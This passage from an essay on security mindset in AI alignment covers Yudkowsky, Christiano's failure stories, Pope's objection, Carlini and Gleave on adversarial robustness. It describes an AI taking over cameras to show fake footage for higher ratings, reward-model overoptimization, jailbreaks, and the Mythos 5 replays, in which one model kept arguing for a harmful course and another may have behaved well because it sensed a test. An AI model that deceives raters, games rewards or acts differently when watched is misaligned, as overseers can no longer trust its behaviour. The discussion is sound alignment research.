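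Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A computer security expert in the dialogue describes a program that fails so rarely that testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find a failure before the end of the universe, although an intelligent attacker might find one. She adds that the attacker matters less than the optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for unusual outcomes. Training against a reward model is such a force, so the point applies even if nobody attacks the finished system.

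Yudkowsky distinguishes two levels of skill. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer worried about stolen passwords might hide the password file, encrypt it, then hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do that. The deeper skill is to stop assuming that nobody can read the file. The computer can store only a one-way hash of each password, which is a scrambled version that can't be turned back into the password. It checks a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the results, so an attacker who reads the file doesn't get a password to type in.

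Applied to AI, this means choosing designs that stay safe even if an assumption is wrong. For example, Yudkowsky would rather have a self-improving system measure its own improvement and stop for approval after a set amount than have its designers assume that it can't improve much overnight. Safety then doesn't depend on how fast the system improves. By this standard, blocking one jailbreak after another is ordinary paranoia. An attack contributes more when it exposes an assumption that designers can then stop relying on.

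The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made something like this his daily routine, as he described in *My research methodology*. He wants a training method that will never produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he thinks of one, he rejects or changes the method, even if the story is unlikely. If he can't, he works out the method in more detail, which makes it easier to find a flaw.

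Christiano's first example is an AI that watches the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would show after each possible plan, and picks the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters'. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show pleasant fake footage, which gets a higher rating than any real outcome. He next considers giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. In the failure story for that approach, the assistants can't access what the AI has learned about events off camera.

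He also attacks his own stories. In one, an AI simulates the world atom by atom, including the computer it runs on. He realized that the story contradicted itself, because no computer could simulate itself in that much detail. But a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are alien to people, raised the same difficulty.

This is attack research on proposals rather than on working systems. It is quick because thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how real models behave, and a single plausible failure story can rule out a whole family of methods before anyone builds them. But no experiment settles whether a story is plausible. Christiano put the chance of finding a method without any plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He expected that even with such a method, practical work would take far more effort than theory, and that experiments might reveal unforeseen problems.

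### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually ruin it, but researchers can swap neighboring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also train two copies of a model on different tasks and add together the resulting weight changes to get one model that does both.

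His main point is that computer security has an intelligent opponent and training usually doesn't. A defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks today will stop almost none once attackers adapt. But if a training technique produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, nobody is working to lower that figure. Users do try to jailbreak finished models, but the models don't try to jailbreak themselves.

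Pope also denies that alignment requires perfect robustness. Any person, however moral, would act badly under enough pain or exhaustion, but we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. Decent people avoid such situations when they can, and Pope thinks it would be far easier to build an AI that avoids inputs likely to corrupt it than one that withstands them all.

Pope is right that nobody redesigns the attack each time a developer improves a training method. The comparison with people is also a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as a sign of misalignment. But he leaves out the part of Yudkowsky's argument that is about optimization in general. Gao and his coauthors optimized against a reward model until its scores were no longer meaningful, with no hostile intelligence involved. Pope himself notes that developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function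 rewards.

Pope's 99 percent is the chance that a technique produces an AI with good values, not the share of runs in which a model behaves well. A model that behaved well in 99 percent of its runs would still fail 10,000 times a day if it ran a million times a day.

The replays of the Mythos 5 incident are mixed evidence on whether models will avoid situations that lead them astray. Mythos 5 kept producing bad arguments for staying on a harmful course. Other models gave up the attack more often, and Opus 5.5 did so every time, although Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was aware that it might be in a test.

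### Choosing an easier problem

Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples, because "you're going to lose." His field had spent ten years on images that a five-year-old can label, and alignment researchers have a harder problem and perhaps less time. He thought there were many ways to choose a different problem but left his audience to find them. He had introduced himself as one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment.

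Someone asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, since a model reads perhaps a thousand words from a limited vocabulary, while an image can have a million continuously varying numbers. He agreed that it might, but he worried more that if someone did solve the problem for text, nobody would be able to tell.

Gleave and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They would count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Even by this low standard, in March 2023 they saw a 20 percent chance that it would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved. They were most interested in alignment methods that still work when the models involved have exploitable weaknesses, both because of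 these odds and because few people were studying such methods.

Yudkowsky and Pope also want to avoid a contest with a hostile intelligence, though they disagree about how hard that is and agree on little else here. Yudkowsky thinks developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, and Pope wants training methods that don't create an opponent.

Suppose a developer plans to optimize a chatbot as hard as possible against a reward model. The plan works only if the reward model accurately scores every answer that training could find. Achieving that is at least as hard as the problem Carlini's field failed to solve. If the developer instead stops early and checks the results with new human ratings, the chatbot will improve less, but the reward model only has to be accurate on answers fairly close to those it was trained on.
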